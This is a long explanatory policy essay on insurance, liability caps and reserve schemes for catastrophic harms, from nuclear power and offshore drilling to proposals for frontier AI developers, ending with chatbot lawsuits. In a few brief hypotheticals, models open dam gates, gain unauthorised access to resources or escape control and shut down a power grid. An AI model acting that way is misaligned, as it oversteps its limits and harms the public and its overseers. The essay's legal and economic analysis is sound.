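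### Nuclear power: what insurers would sell

The United States has run the best-known scheme of this kind since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. According to *Senate Report 109-99*, Congress wanted to make sure there was money for the victims of a nuclear accident. It also feared that the risk of enormous liability would make insurance unaffordable and stop companies from building reactors.

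According to a White House paper in the Ford Library, the original limit of $560 million per accident combined $60 million of cover that private insurers were willing to sell with $500 million promised by the government. James Ramey, the executive director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, had proposed the $500 million and later described it as a compromise between people in the industry who wanted unlimited government backing and members of Congress who wanted none. Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry, reported that Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the Act's sponsors, said they chose the figure because they did not want to frighten the country or Congress to death.

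Congress could have based the sum in the Act on an estimate of the harm. A government study published that year put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 serious injuries and $7 billion of property damage, more than 12 times that sum.

For large reactors, Congress later replaced the government's $500 million with a promise by all reactor owners to pay after an accident at any one of them. The table gives the amounts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* of July 2025.

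| Layer | Amount per accident | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | A pool of insurance companies, in return for annual premiums |
| Retrospective premiums | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all | The owners of all 95 covered reactors |
| Surcharge | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion in all | The same owners |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | No fixed amount | Congress decides |

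The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the first layer of coverage for a nuclear accident is the most liability insurance a site can buy. Reactor owners pay for the second layer, so its size depends on the number of reactors. If 20 closed, victims would have about $3 billion less to draw on, although an accident at one of the others would be just as destructive. Owners also don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the whole second layer would take about seven years.

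Owners of reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts pay nothing into the second layer. They must buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance under a formula based on the reactor's capacity and the number of people living nearby, which are rough indicators of possible harm. The government covers the rest up to a total of $560 million, the same total Congress chose in 1957.

The Act also directs claims towards the reactor's owner, which lawyers call channelling. *Atomic Energy*, a Michigan Law Review account of the legislation, reports that the government's promise originally covered the operator and "any other person who may be liable". Reactor owners must now assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service. Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the operator, the designer or a valve supplier made the mistake,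 and insurers don't have to write large policies for each of them. But a supplier whose faulty part causes a disaster may pay the victims nothing.

Some outside parties still want more protection than the Act gives them. Japan has agreed to help fund new reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reproduces part of a Financial Times report, describes a dispute over whether Japanese lenders could be liable for an accident at these reactors. American officials had told the lenders they would not be liable, but as of July 2026 no binding legal text included that promise.

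After a severe release of radiation, owners must also waive most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Victims of a less serious accident, such as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, may have to prove it. In 1995, a federal appeals court held that the Three Mile Island operators' duty of care was to keep within the government's radiation limits, so juries could not decide for themselves what was reasonable. The standard of care therefore came from safety regulations rather than from the Act, which provided the money for compensation.

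The insurance worked well at Three Mile Island. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurers had money available for them. They paid living expenses in advance and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the cost of claims and litigation at about $71 million, about half of the $140 million that private insurers had available at the time. No American accident has reached the second layer of coverage, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners would pay.

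### Whether the nuclear scheme encourages care

If an accident at one reactor caused $100 billion of damage, its owner would owe a retrospective premium of about $166 million, including the surcharge. Owners of other reactors across the country would owe the same amount for each one. The Act thus gives victims far more than most single owners could pay, but it barely distinguishes between the owner who caused the accident and the owners who did not.

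Owners have another reason to be careful, since an accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars. They also have a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, describes how owners and insurers monitor plants. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations to the owners. A second insurer, which the owners control, covers damage to the plants. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. When one company ignored repeated warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

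These inspections partly meet Shavell's condition that insurers can observe care. It is less clear how much owners save on the first-layer premium by taking more care. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2% of the $500 million of cover. An owner that halved its risk would save at most $550,000 a year, which would not pay for many safety improvements. Inspections and the threat of regulation probably affect safety more than the premium does. It is disputed whether insurers could inspect AI companies and price their risk in the same way.

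When a company that runs one of the Department of Energy's own nuclear sites is liable for an accident, the government pays all the damages, up to $16.6 billion. It relies on fines and criminal penalties, rather than liability, to make these companies careful.

### The subsidy argument

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy. Without it, they argue, reactor owners would have to insure against much larger accidents or risk losing more of their own money, and nuclear electricity would cost more. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites a 1982 Sandia National Laboratories study that put the damage from a catastrophic accident as high as $313 billion. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation. Damage to the public there has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports, while liability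 for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion.

NIRS also reports American Nuclear Insurers' reply that every industry has a liability cap in practice, because no company can pay more than it owns. Trout makes the same point and concludes that a cap improves on ordinary liability if it is well above what the company could pay and the company must insure up to that amount. Supporters add that compensation is certain and arrives sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave Congress similar reasons in 2021 when it recommended only modest changes to the Act.

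The reply is convincing for an owner with few assets besides its reactor. A $16 billion accident would bankrupt such an owner, and without the Act the victims would share the insurance and whatever remained after creditors were paid. With the Act, they could eventually recover the full $16 billion. But an owner with $50 billion of assets could pay far more than the Act requires, so the cap is worth a good deal to that owner. The reply also doesn't address the harm above $16.3 billion, which victims or taxpayers would have to bear.

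The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of an accident that exceeds the cap. If the largest plausible accident would cause $300 billion of harm, about $284 billion would be uncovered. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, the expected uncovered harm is about $284,000 per reactor per year, roughly a quarter of the average premium. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is about $28 million, roughly 25 times the premium. It isn't possible to tell from past claims which probability is closer, because no American accident has gone beyond the first layer of cover. Engineers have to estimate the probability from models of how reactors fail.

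### Offshore oil: a ceiling set by Congress

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes whoever is responsible for a spill strictly liable for the cost of removing the oil and for the damage it does. For offshore drilling, the law caps damages but not removal costs. The cap started at $75 million, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $168 million by 2023. It does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule.

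A company that drills in federal waters must show that it can pay a set amount, from $35 million to $150 million, through insurance, a bond, a guarantee or its own finances. Regulators base the amount on the largest spill the facility could cause, and they require the full $150 million if that spill would exceed 105,000 barrels.

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. A federal court later found that 3.19 million barrels had reached the water, about 30 times the volume at which the top requirement applies. By 2018, BP put the total cost at about $65 billion before tax, which is more than 400 times the maximum security. That total includes roughly $10 billion of government penalties, which a fund for victims would not need to cover, but the remainder is still more than 300 times the maximum security.

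Victims received compensation mainly because BP was rich. It waived the damages cap within weeks, agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund, and stayed solvent. A small driller with the same $150 million of security might have caused the same spill and gone bankrupt.

The required sum rises with estimated harm up to a point, since a facility that could spill more oil must show that it has more money. But Congress set the range by negotiation. It originally required $150 million of every offshore facility, then lowered the usual minimum to $35 million in 1996 after operators complained that the rule was too broad and too expensive. A regulator who expected a spill to cost $10 billion could not demand proof of more than $150 million. After Deepwater Horizon, some senators tried to raise the damages cap to $10 billion. Opponents said that only the largest oil companies could operate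 under such a limit, and the bill failed. Their objection had merit, as Shavell's work on asset requirements helps to explain, but keeping the lower cap left the public with the risk that a smaller company could not pay.

### Sums based on an estimate: rocket launches and closure bonds

American regulators come closer to basing the required sum on estimated harm when they license rocket launches. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each launch and requires the company to insure against it. For injuries and damage to outsiders, the agency's rules include losses with a probability of at least one in 10 million, a far stricter test than the 1-in-200 standard for European insurers.

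Even here, the launch company never has to buy more than $500 million of insurance against claims by outsiders, or more than the world market will sell at a reasonable cost if that is less. The government may pay another $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1988, and the company is liable for anything above that. The agency can make its estimate before any accident because it knows the rocket's path, how much fuel it carries and how many people live underneath. Such an estimate needs a good physical model of how the harm would happen.

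Closure bonds cover a cost that is almost certain. A coal mine will eventually stop producing, and somebody will have to refill the pits and replant the land. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, an operator must normally post a bond before it gets a permit. If the operator abandons the site, the regulator can claim the money and do the work. The bond therefore has to cover what the regulator would pay to finish the job, which engineers can estimate from the site plan.

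Federal rules for hazardous-waste sites work in much the same way. The owner must estimate what an outside contractor would charge to close the site when closure would be most expensive, and set up a trust fund, a bond, insurance or another approved guarantee for that amount. The rules tailor accident cover to the site much less. Every site must have at least $1 million in cover for each sudden accident, and landfills and similar sites must have another $3 million for each gradual one, such as a slow leak into groundwater. These minimums date from 1982 and do not vary with the size of the site.

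A good estimate does not help if the security is weak. Some states let large coal companies "self-bond", meaning the companies promised to pay for the clean-up and showed that their finances were strong, without handing over money or buying a guarantee. When coal prices fell, three of the biggest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy within nine months in 2015 and 2016. Regulators then had to negotiate with bankrupt companies for proper security.

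## Proposals to make AI developers hold reserves or insurance

A developer with $50 billion of assets that owes $200 billion in damages will leave its victims at least $150 billion short. California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires large developers to report on their risks and safeguards, but not to hold insurance or a reserve. It limits financial penalties to $1 million. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, contrast SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that dealt more directly with companies' liability for harm and that the governor vetoed in 2024.

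Proposals to cover damages that AI developers could not pay themselves borrow from industries that have already faced this problem. Most of these proposals need a liability rule to work. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group whose draft report had suggested that insurance alone would lead AI companies to bear the costs of the harm they cause. A liability policy pays only what its holder owes, so the insurer pays nothing if a court finds that the developer is not liable.

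### Insurance as a condition of a permit

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research organisation, wrote two model acts for Congress. Its *Release* (2024) announced the first, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would create a federal agency to regulate frontier AI. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the act clause by clause. The agency would sort AI systems into tiers, and developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for their hardware, for training a model, for possessing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deploying it.

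The agency could require developers to have insurance when they apply for a permit. It would also score each application, partly on the applicant's plan for securing liability insurance or otherwise reducing its risks, and a panel of three officials would decide the result. According to the blogger thezvi, the agency would set the amount of cover. Thezvi mentions no prudence or fiduciary test of whether that amount is adequate. The agency would have to update its criteria at least once a year. Thezvi welcomes compulsory insurance but worries that the scoring gives officials so much discretion that companies could not tell in advance what would earn them a permit.

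The act's liability section is much more specific. It gives developers a duty of care and also makes them strictly liable, except for bona fide errors. Courts could add punitive damages. A developer could not argue in its defense that nobody could have foreseen its model's misalignment, or pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Liability would also be joint and several, so if a court held two companies responsible for the same harm, a victim could collect the whole award from either. If the developer ran out of money, this could matter more than its insurance policy, provided that a richer company was also liable.

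The second model act, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, is narrower, as the Center for AI Policy (2025) described it. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and would require others to have independent auditors confirm their safeguards before deploying a frontier system. In its announcement, the Center promises a "standard of care" and clear liability rules but doesn't mention insurance or reserves. In *Model Legislation* (2025), it offers the act to congressional offices to use in whole or in part, so a legislator could adopt the liability rules without the permits.

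The 2024 act borrows its financial responsibility requirement from offshore drilling, where the required sum depends on how many barrels of oil a facility could spill. An AI agency would need a different measure of potential harm to set the sum.

### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

Trout's proposal follows the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act more closely. It would apply a special liability rule to any "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define such events by a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, a type of threat such as biological weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure.

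The definition also covers near misses. Suppose a model opened the gates of a dam, and an engineer closed them after the water had flooded some fields but before it reached a town. The developer would be strictly liable for the damage to the fields. It could still argue that a farmer had wrongfully caused the damage or failed to limit it, but having been careful would not be a defense.

The boundary would matter a lot because a different liability rule would apply on each side of it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which "AI incidents" qualify for insurance and how much coverage each level of severity requires. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but after a cyberattack, investigators might argue for years about whether the attacker needed the model's help.

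As with nuclear power, victims could sue only the developer, not the companies that supplied its chips or deployed its model. This would let insurers sell the developer more coverage at a lower price.

Liability would also have a cap, and the developer would have to insure against it. Trout doesn't set a figure but suggests that a cap much higher than, for example, $200 billion would not make developers more careful. Beyond some point, they would have few useful precautions left to take against very rare disasters, so they would respond to greater liability by building less AI. On Shavell's analysis, building less could benefit society if the work was dangerous enough. Trout answers that frontier AI may also greatly benefit people who don't pay for it, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable.

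Apart from developers' inability to pay, there are two further arguments for making insurance compulsory. The first is that the companies that most underestimate the danger of frontier AI are likely to invest the most and pull ahead of more cautious rivals. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the most over-optimistic bidder wins and pays too much. A premium makes even the most optimistic developer pay, before any disaster, an amount based on someone else's estimate of the danger. The second is that compulsory cover prevents safer developers from opting out and leaving insurers with only the riskiest customers.

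Trout also expects insurers to make the industry safer. Normally, an insurer has little reason to pay for safety research that also helps its competitors. But the possible losses from frontier AI are so large that insurers would probably have to form a single pool, as they did for nuclear power. The pool would keep the benefit of any research it funded, and it could lobby for stricter regulation for the same reason. To stop the pool from overcharging, the government could regulate its premiums or encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Trout does not think insurance could fully replace regulation.

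The scheme's weakness is that it depends on more coverage than insurers may be willing to sell. After nearly 70 years, the nuclear pool offers $500 million per site, and a $200 billion policy would be 400 times as large. Trout would leave strictly uninsurable risks to the government, and *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a formal role for the government in a three-tier scheme. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance for the rarest and largest events. Taxpayers would probably back most of the payout in a $200 billion disaster.

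### Making other developers pay the excess

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the responsible developer's competitors pay the damages it cannot cover. The proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations, which licensed insurers generally have to join. When a member becomes insolvent, the association pays that member's policyholders' claims, usually up to a limit, and collects the money from the other members.

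In the AI version, a court would first have to find a developer liable for a catastrophe under whatever liability law applied. The developer would pay until it had nothing left. The other frontier developers would then have to cover the remaining damages in proportion to the risk each one posed. Nobody would have to set money aside beforehand, so the scheme resembles the second layer of nuclear cover more than a reserve.

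Friedman suggests estimating riskiness with a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also uses formulas to set what each bank pays. Friedman argues that a safer developer would owe less under such a formula, but the suggested inputs mostly measure size. A developer that doubled its spending on safety tests would owe the same amount unless the formula also accounted for its safeguards.

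The scheme relies more on developers watching one another. Suppose the $50 billion developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss and could halve that chance for $600 million a year. The precaution would reduce its own expected payments by only $250 million a year (0.5% of $50 billion), so the developer would not take it. Its competitors would owe the other $150 billion of the loss, so the precaution would reduce their combined expected payments by $750 million a year. They would have good reason to press the developer to take the precaution, or even to pay for it themselves.

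Each competitor would get only part of that saving, however. With four competitors of equal share, each would save less than $190 million a year and would prefer the other three to do the work. Competitors also can't normally inspect one another's models. Friedman expects them to overcome these problems through agreements on safety practices and outside audits, or by setting up a mutual insurer that offers more cover to companies with better safeguards. Many of the largest American law firms, which compete fiercely for clients, already insure one another this way. A statute might include an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such agreements are legal.

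Shared liability would also make alignment tools more valuable to the companies that invent them. These tools help developers detect and prevent dangerous behaviour in their models, but competitors can easily copy them, so the inventor may earn little. If every developer might have to pay for the others' disasters, each would benefit from giving its tools away. Friedman hopes this would counteract the race between companies, in which any developer that slows down to work on safety risks falling behind.

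One objection is that a developer will take more risks if others pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer pay as much as it can first. A developer that could pay only $50 billion of a $200 billion harm would lose that $50 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme would not make it less careful. Rival companies would cover the remaining $150 billion, which victims would bear under ordinary liability, and rivals are much better placed than victims to demand precautions.

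Friedman is less sure that bankrupting the developer is always wise. The developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy its models and hire its staff after the bankruptcy. The law could therefore set the trigger for competitors' payments at a fixed sum, at a percentage of what the developer could pay, or wherever an official decided. With a fixed trigger of $20 billion, the developer would keep $30 billion of its assets, and its competitors would owe $180 billion. To restore the developer's incentive to be careful, the law could treat the competitors' payments as a loan to it, or restrict its access to government grants. If an official set the trigger, no developer could calculate in advance how much it might owe.

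Friedman acknowledges in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that legislators would also have to decide who belongs to the scheme and which events count. A developer just below the size threshold would owe nothing, and collecting from a foreign developer could be difficult. Even with broad membership, the scheme would not raise enough money for every disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

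### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes bringing in investors from outside the industry by adapting the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a special company, which would hold it in safe assets as collateral. Each year, the AI developer would pay the investors a "coupon", which works like an insurance premium. If a catastrophe met the bond's definition, some or all of the collateral would go towards the payouts. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

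The money from the bonds would exist before an accident, and the developer could not spend it on data centres. Developers could issue the bonds voluntarily. Regulators could also make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a licence, but the proposal doesn't specify the amount.

If the expected annual loss is a fraction L of the collateral, and investors demand a "risk multiple" m on top, the yearly coupon is

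L + mL.

Past catastrophe bonds have had risk multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly understood dangers. Reti and Weil assume an expected annual loss of 2% of the collateral and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the collateral each year, or five to seven times the expected loss. They guess that five large developers might each spend $10 million a year, which would support a total of $350 million to $500 million in collateral. They think regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

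The coupon would also depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. Every developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to its rating. Reti and Weil expect the index to draw on evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities. Developers would have to disclose more about their risks and submit to outside audits before investors would buy the bonds.

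In a small market, the surcharge would have little effect. If the safest developer paid 10% and the riskiest paid 14%, the difference on a $100 million bond would be $4 million a year, whereas frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, according to Reti and Weil. On a $5 billion bond, the difference would be $200 million a year, enough to justify some expensive precautions.

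A bond also needs a precise trigger. If it pays out after a court awards damages, investors can be fairly sure the developer was responsible, but victims may wait years. A "parametric" trigger depends on something measurable, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources. It pays out quickly, but the measurement may be a poor guide to the harm. An industry-wide trigger would release the money when total losses from AI passed a set level, which avoids arguments over whose model was to blame but makes each developer's conduct less important. Reti and Weil suggest combining these methods. A technical failure could move the collateral into escrow, where neither side could use it, and a court's finding of liability could then release it.

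Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricane losses are largely unrelated to stock prices. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, could lower technology share prices just when bondholders lost their collateral. Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against those shares. They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally stay away because they did not trust the trigger or the index.

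### Capital buffers on the banking model

A capital requirement would make developers rely on their own shareholders' money. The usual model is Basel III, the international agreement on bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It requires a bank's common equity, essentially the money shareholders have invested and left in the business, to equal at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Another 2.5% forms a buffer. A bank that dips into this buffer can keep operating, but it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses until it restores the buffer.

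A similar rule for AI would apply at all times, not only after an accident, to any developer above a certain size, and a regulator would set the formula. If the developer caused harm, its shareholders would lose their money first, and the rule would provide no money beyond their stake in the company. Like Shavell's minimum asset requirement, the rule would preserve shareholders' reasons to take care but might keep out smaller developers.

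Risk weights don't transfer easily from banks. A bank mostly loses money when its assets, such as loans, go bad, whereas a developer could cause a catastrophe with a model that appears on its balance sheet at a fraction of the possible damage. The part of Basel III that deals with operational risk, which includes fraud, system failures and legal claims, comes closer. It charges 12% of the first €1 billion of a bank's income on a special measure, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. If a regulator applied the same percentages in dollars to a developer with $40 billion of such income, the result would be

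$0.12 billion + $4.35 billion + $1.8 billion = $6.27 billion.

The Basel formula can then adjust the charge for the bank's average losses over the previous ten years. A company with no past losses would get a reduction of about 46%, so the developer would need only $3.4 billion. Bank supervisors are allowed to switch this adjustment off, and an AI regulator would have good reason to do the same, because otherwise every developer would get the reduction until the first catastrophe.

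Capital is the difference between what a company owns and what it owes, so a developer could hold all of it in chips and data centres that would be hard to sell after a disaster, rather than in cash. Basel III deals with this in a separate rule, which requires banks to keep enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. An operating buffer for a developer could work in the same way, paying for emergency help to victims and for the staff who keep dangerous models secure, even while lenders were trying to get their money back.

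### Who would pay for a $200 billion loss

Suppose a court holds the $50 billion developer liable for the entire $200 billion, and the developer has no other debts and can turn all its assets into cash. The table leaves out premiums, coupons and legal costs. Where a scheme doesn't specify an important figure, the table uses an assumed one, marked as such.

| Scheme | Developer pays | Others pay | Victims go without | What the scheme leaves open |
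|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, no insurance | $50 billion | Nothing | $150 billion | – |
| 2024 model act, with a $20 billion policy (assumed) | $50 billion | Insurer: $20 billion | $130 billion | Size of the policy, and whether another company is also liable |
| Trout, with a fully insured cap of $200 billion (assumed) | Nothing | Insurers: $200 billion | Nothing | The cap, and how much cover insurers would sell |
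| Friedman, after the developer exhausts its assets | $50 billion | Other developers: $150 billion | Nothing, if the others can pay | Membership, the risk formula and the final choice of trigger |
| Catastrophe bonds with $500 million of collateral | $50 billion | Investors: $0.5 billion | $149.5 billion | The trigger, and any compulsory minimum |
| Capital rule requiring $10 billion (assumed) | $50 billion | Nothing | $150 billion | The whole formula |

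The capital rule does not change the result because the developer already has more than the required amount. The rule would matter if the developer had been about to borrow heavily or pay most of its assets to shareholders. For the developer's capital to cover the whole loss, a regulator would have to require $200 billion, four times what the developer has.

Bonds could in theory fill the gap, but $150 billion of collateral would cost $15 billion to $21 billion a year at the coupons Reti and Weil expect. A company with $50 billion of assets could not pay that for long.

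Whether victims would benefit from Trout's scheme depends on the liability cap. If a disaster caused $200 billion in harm and the developer had $50 billion, victims could recover at most $50 billion from it under ordinary liability. With a $100 billion cap, insurers would pay $100 billion and the developer would keep its $50 billion. Victims would bear the other $100 billion, but would still recover more than under ordinary liability. With a $40 billion cap, they would recover $10 billion less than under ordinary liability, and they could not sue anyone else because liability would be exclusive.

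Friedman's scheme depends on competitors being able to pay. If four other developers had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total riskiness, they would owe $60 billion, $45 billion, $30 billion and $15 billion. If the second had only $25 billion, $20 billion of its share would go unpaid, and the law would need a rule on whether the other three owed that too. A disaster serious enough to bankrupt one developer might also lead customers and investors to abandon the rest. The nuclear version of this scheme is more reliable because owners of undamaged reactors can usually keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere.

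Legislators could combine the schemes. Friedman points out that commercial insurance would raise the level at which the other developers began to pay. With a $20 billion policy, for example, the insurer would pay $20 billion, the responsible developer would pay $50 billion, and its competitors would pay $130 billion.

The liability rule could change these figures more than the choice of scheme would. Much of the harm from a blackout is lost business, for which most courts award nothing. If the victims could recover only $80 billion, the developer would pay $50 billion and its competitors $30 billion under Friedman's scheme, and the other $120 billion of harm would go uncompensated. Under ordinary negligence, none of them would pay anything if a jury found that the developer had taken reasonable care.

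### An illustrative duty to hold a prudent amount

Legislators could also borrow the prudence standard directly. The following clause is only an illustration:

> A frontier developer must hold insurance, or security that its other creditors cannot reach, against the third-party claims that its models could foreseeably cause. The amount must be what a prudent person responsible for paying those claims would hold.

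The clause includes the phrase "responsible for paying third-party claims" because the older test from Harvard College v. Amory, based on how prudent people manage their own affairs, would not work. A prudent owner of a company with limited liability might hold very little in reserve for a disaster, since most of the cost would fall on strangers. The clause instead follows the pension statute ERISA and compares the developer with someone who does a particular job well. The closest real examples are the actuaries who set reserves for liability insurers. A court would need their expert testimony, and they would need evidence about AI.

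The clause adopts the duty of prudence from fiduciary law but not the other fiduciary duties. Unlike the beneficiaries of a trust, the victims of a future model are unknown, so a regulator would have to act for them before an accident. The statute should also state that the duty of prudence takes priority over shareholders' wish to spend the money on other things, such as a new data centre.

To decide which claims are foreseeable, the regulator would need a list of possible accidents and an estimate of what courts would award after each. Those awards would depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, a developer could argue that it needs almost no reserve because it takes reasonable care and so will owe nothing. The regulator would then have to estimate how likely a jury was to disagree. Strict liability would remove that argument, and the regulator could set the reserve without judging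 how carefully the developer acts.

Even reliable probabilities would not settle how much a developer should hold in reserves or insurance. Suppose everyone agrees that next year a developer has a 20% chance of facing $100 million in claims, a 1% chance of facing $5 billion and a 0.1% chance of facing $200 billion, and that at most one of these can happen.

| What "prudent" might mean | Amount to hold |
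|---|---|
| Enough for 98 years in 100 | $100 million |
| The average yearly cost | $270 million |
| Enough for 99.5% of years, as under Solvency II | $5 billion |
| Enough for 99.95% of years | $200 billion |

A court could interpret "prudent" to support any of these amounts. The estimates matter just as much. If the chance of the $200 billion disaster were 0.6% instead of 0.1%, the amount at the 99.5% level would rise from $5 billion to $200 billion.

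A developer with $50 billion might not be able to hold the prudent amount, and it is unclear from the clause whether the developer must then stop. An AI statute could copy the exception in rocket-launch law, which excuses companies from buying more insurance than the market sells at a reasonable cost, but the required amount would then depend on what insurers were willing to sell. Without the exception, the clause could effectively ban the most dangerous models.

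Courts would find it easier to judge how the developer reached its figure. They could ask whether its directors had considered the obvious kinds of disaster, hired independent experts to estimate the losses, sought quotes from several insurers and revised the figure before releasing a more capable model. As in trust law, the court would look at what the directors knew when they decided. A developer could do all this properly, choose a figure of $5 billion, and then cause $200 billion of harm without having broken the duty.

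If the developer broke the duty, a lawsuit after the disaster would come too late, because a judgment that it should have held $100 billion would not produce the money. Personal liability like that of pension managers would not help either, because no group of directors could cover a shortfall of that size. The regulator would therefore need powers it could use in advance, such as ordering the developer to add to its security, stopping its dividends or suspending a model. Insurance supervisors already intervene in this way, starting at a numerical threshold set by law.

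## The case for borrowing familiar standards

People who want established standards to govern AI developers argue that the standards already apply, that precedent shows what they require, that they adjust as practice improves, that judges and companies know how to use them, and that they cover dangers a narrower statute would miss. These arguments mostly concern reasonable care, and the case for fiduciary duty is weaker.

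### They apply without a new statute

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google under general tort and consumer law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead.

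The companies argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia could cite no authority for such a relationship, but the court found a duty on broader grounds. In Florida, a duty arises whenever an activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" for other people and the defendant can control that risk. The companies had created such a zone by releasing the app to the public. This rule does not limit the duty to customers, so victims of a blackout or an epidemic might also be able to rely on it.

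The court also accepted Garcia's products liability claims, but only for defects in the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages. It would not treat the ideas or expressions in the conversations as a product. It left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, and the answer could decide many later cases.

The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would support a claim. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the ruling's reasoning. It argues that nobody can describe a defect in a chatbot app without describing what the chatbot says, so design can't be separated from expression. It also predicts that several findings could change once the companies presented evidence, but the case settled before they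 had to.

Later cases have not filled the gap. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, most of which concern suicide or psychological harm. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists the unresolved questions in these suits, including whether a chatbot is a product; OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In April, a federal judge let another suit proceed over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg. He killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The judge decided only that a separate state suit over the mother's death did not block this one, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). The mother's case more closely resembles a catastrophe because she was a third party to the conversations. The victims of the Florida State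 University shooting were also third parties. In the suits over that shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned, as Curley (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Public officials have also used general law. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the officials did not wait for federal AI rules.

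English lawyers have reached a similar view without any major rulings. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with government backing, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker (2026), who belonged to the group's panel of experts, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce found no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to AI. The statement does not bind any court, though judges have often cited the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets.

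The Taskforce is much less definite about the companies that train general-purpose models. It thinks they are likely to be liable if an AI system acts autonomously and causes foreseeable harm, but unlikely to be liable if a criminal misuses the system, unless it was obviously dangerous. Victims of a power grid shutdown would therefore have a stronger claim against the developer if its model had escaped control and caused the shutdown than if a human attacker had caused it using the model's code.

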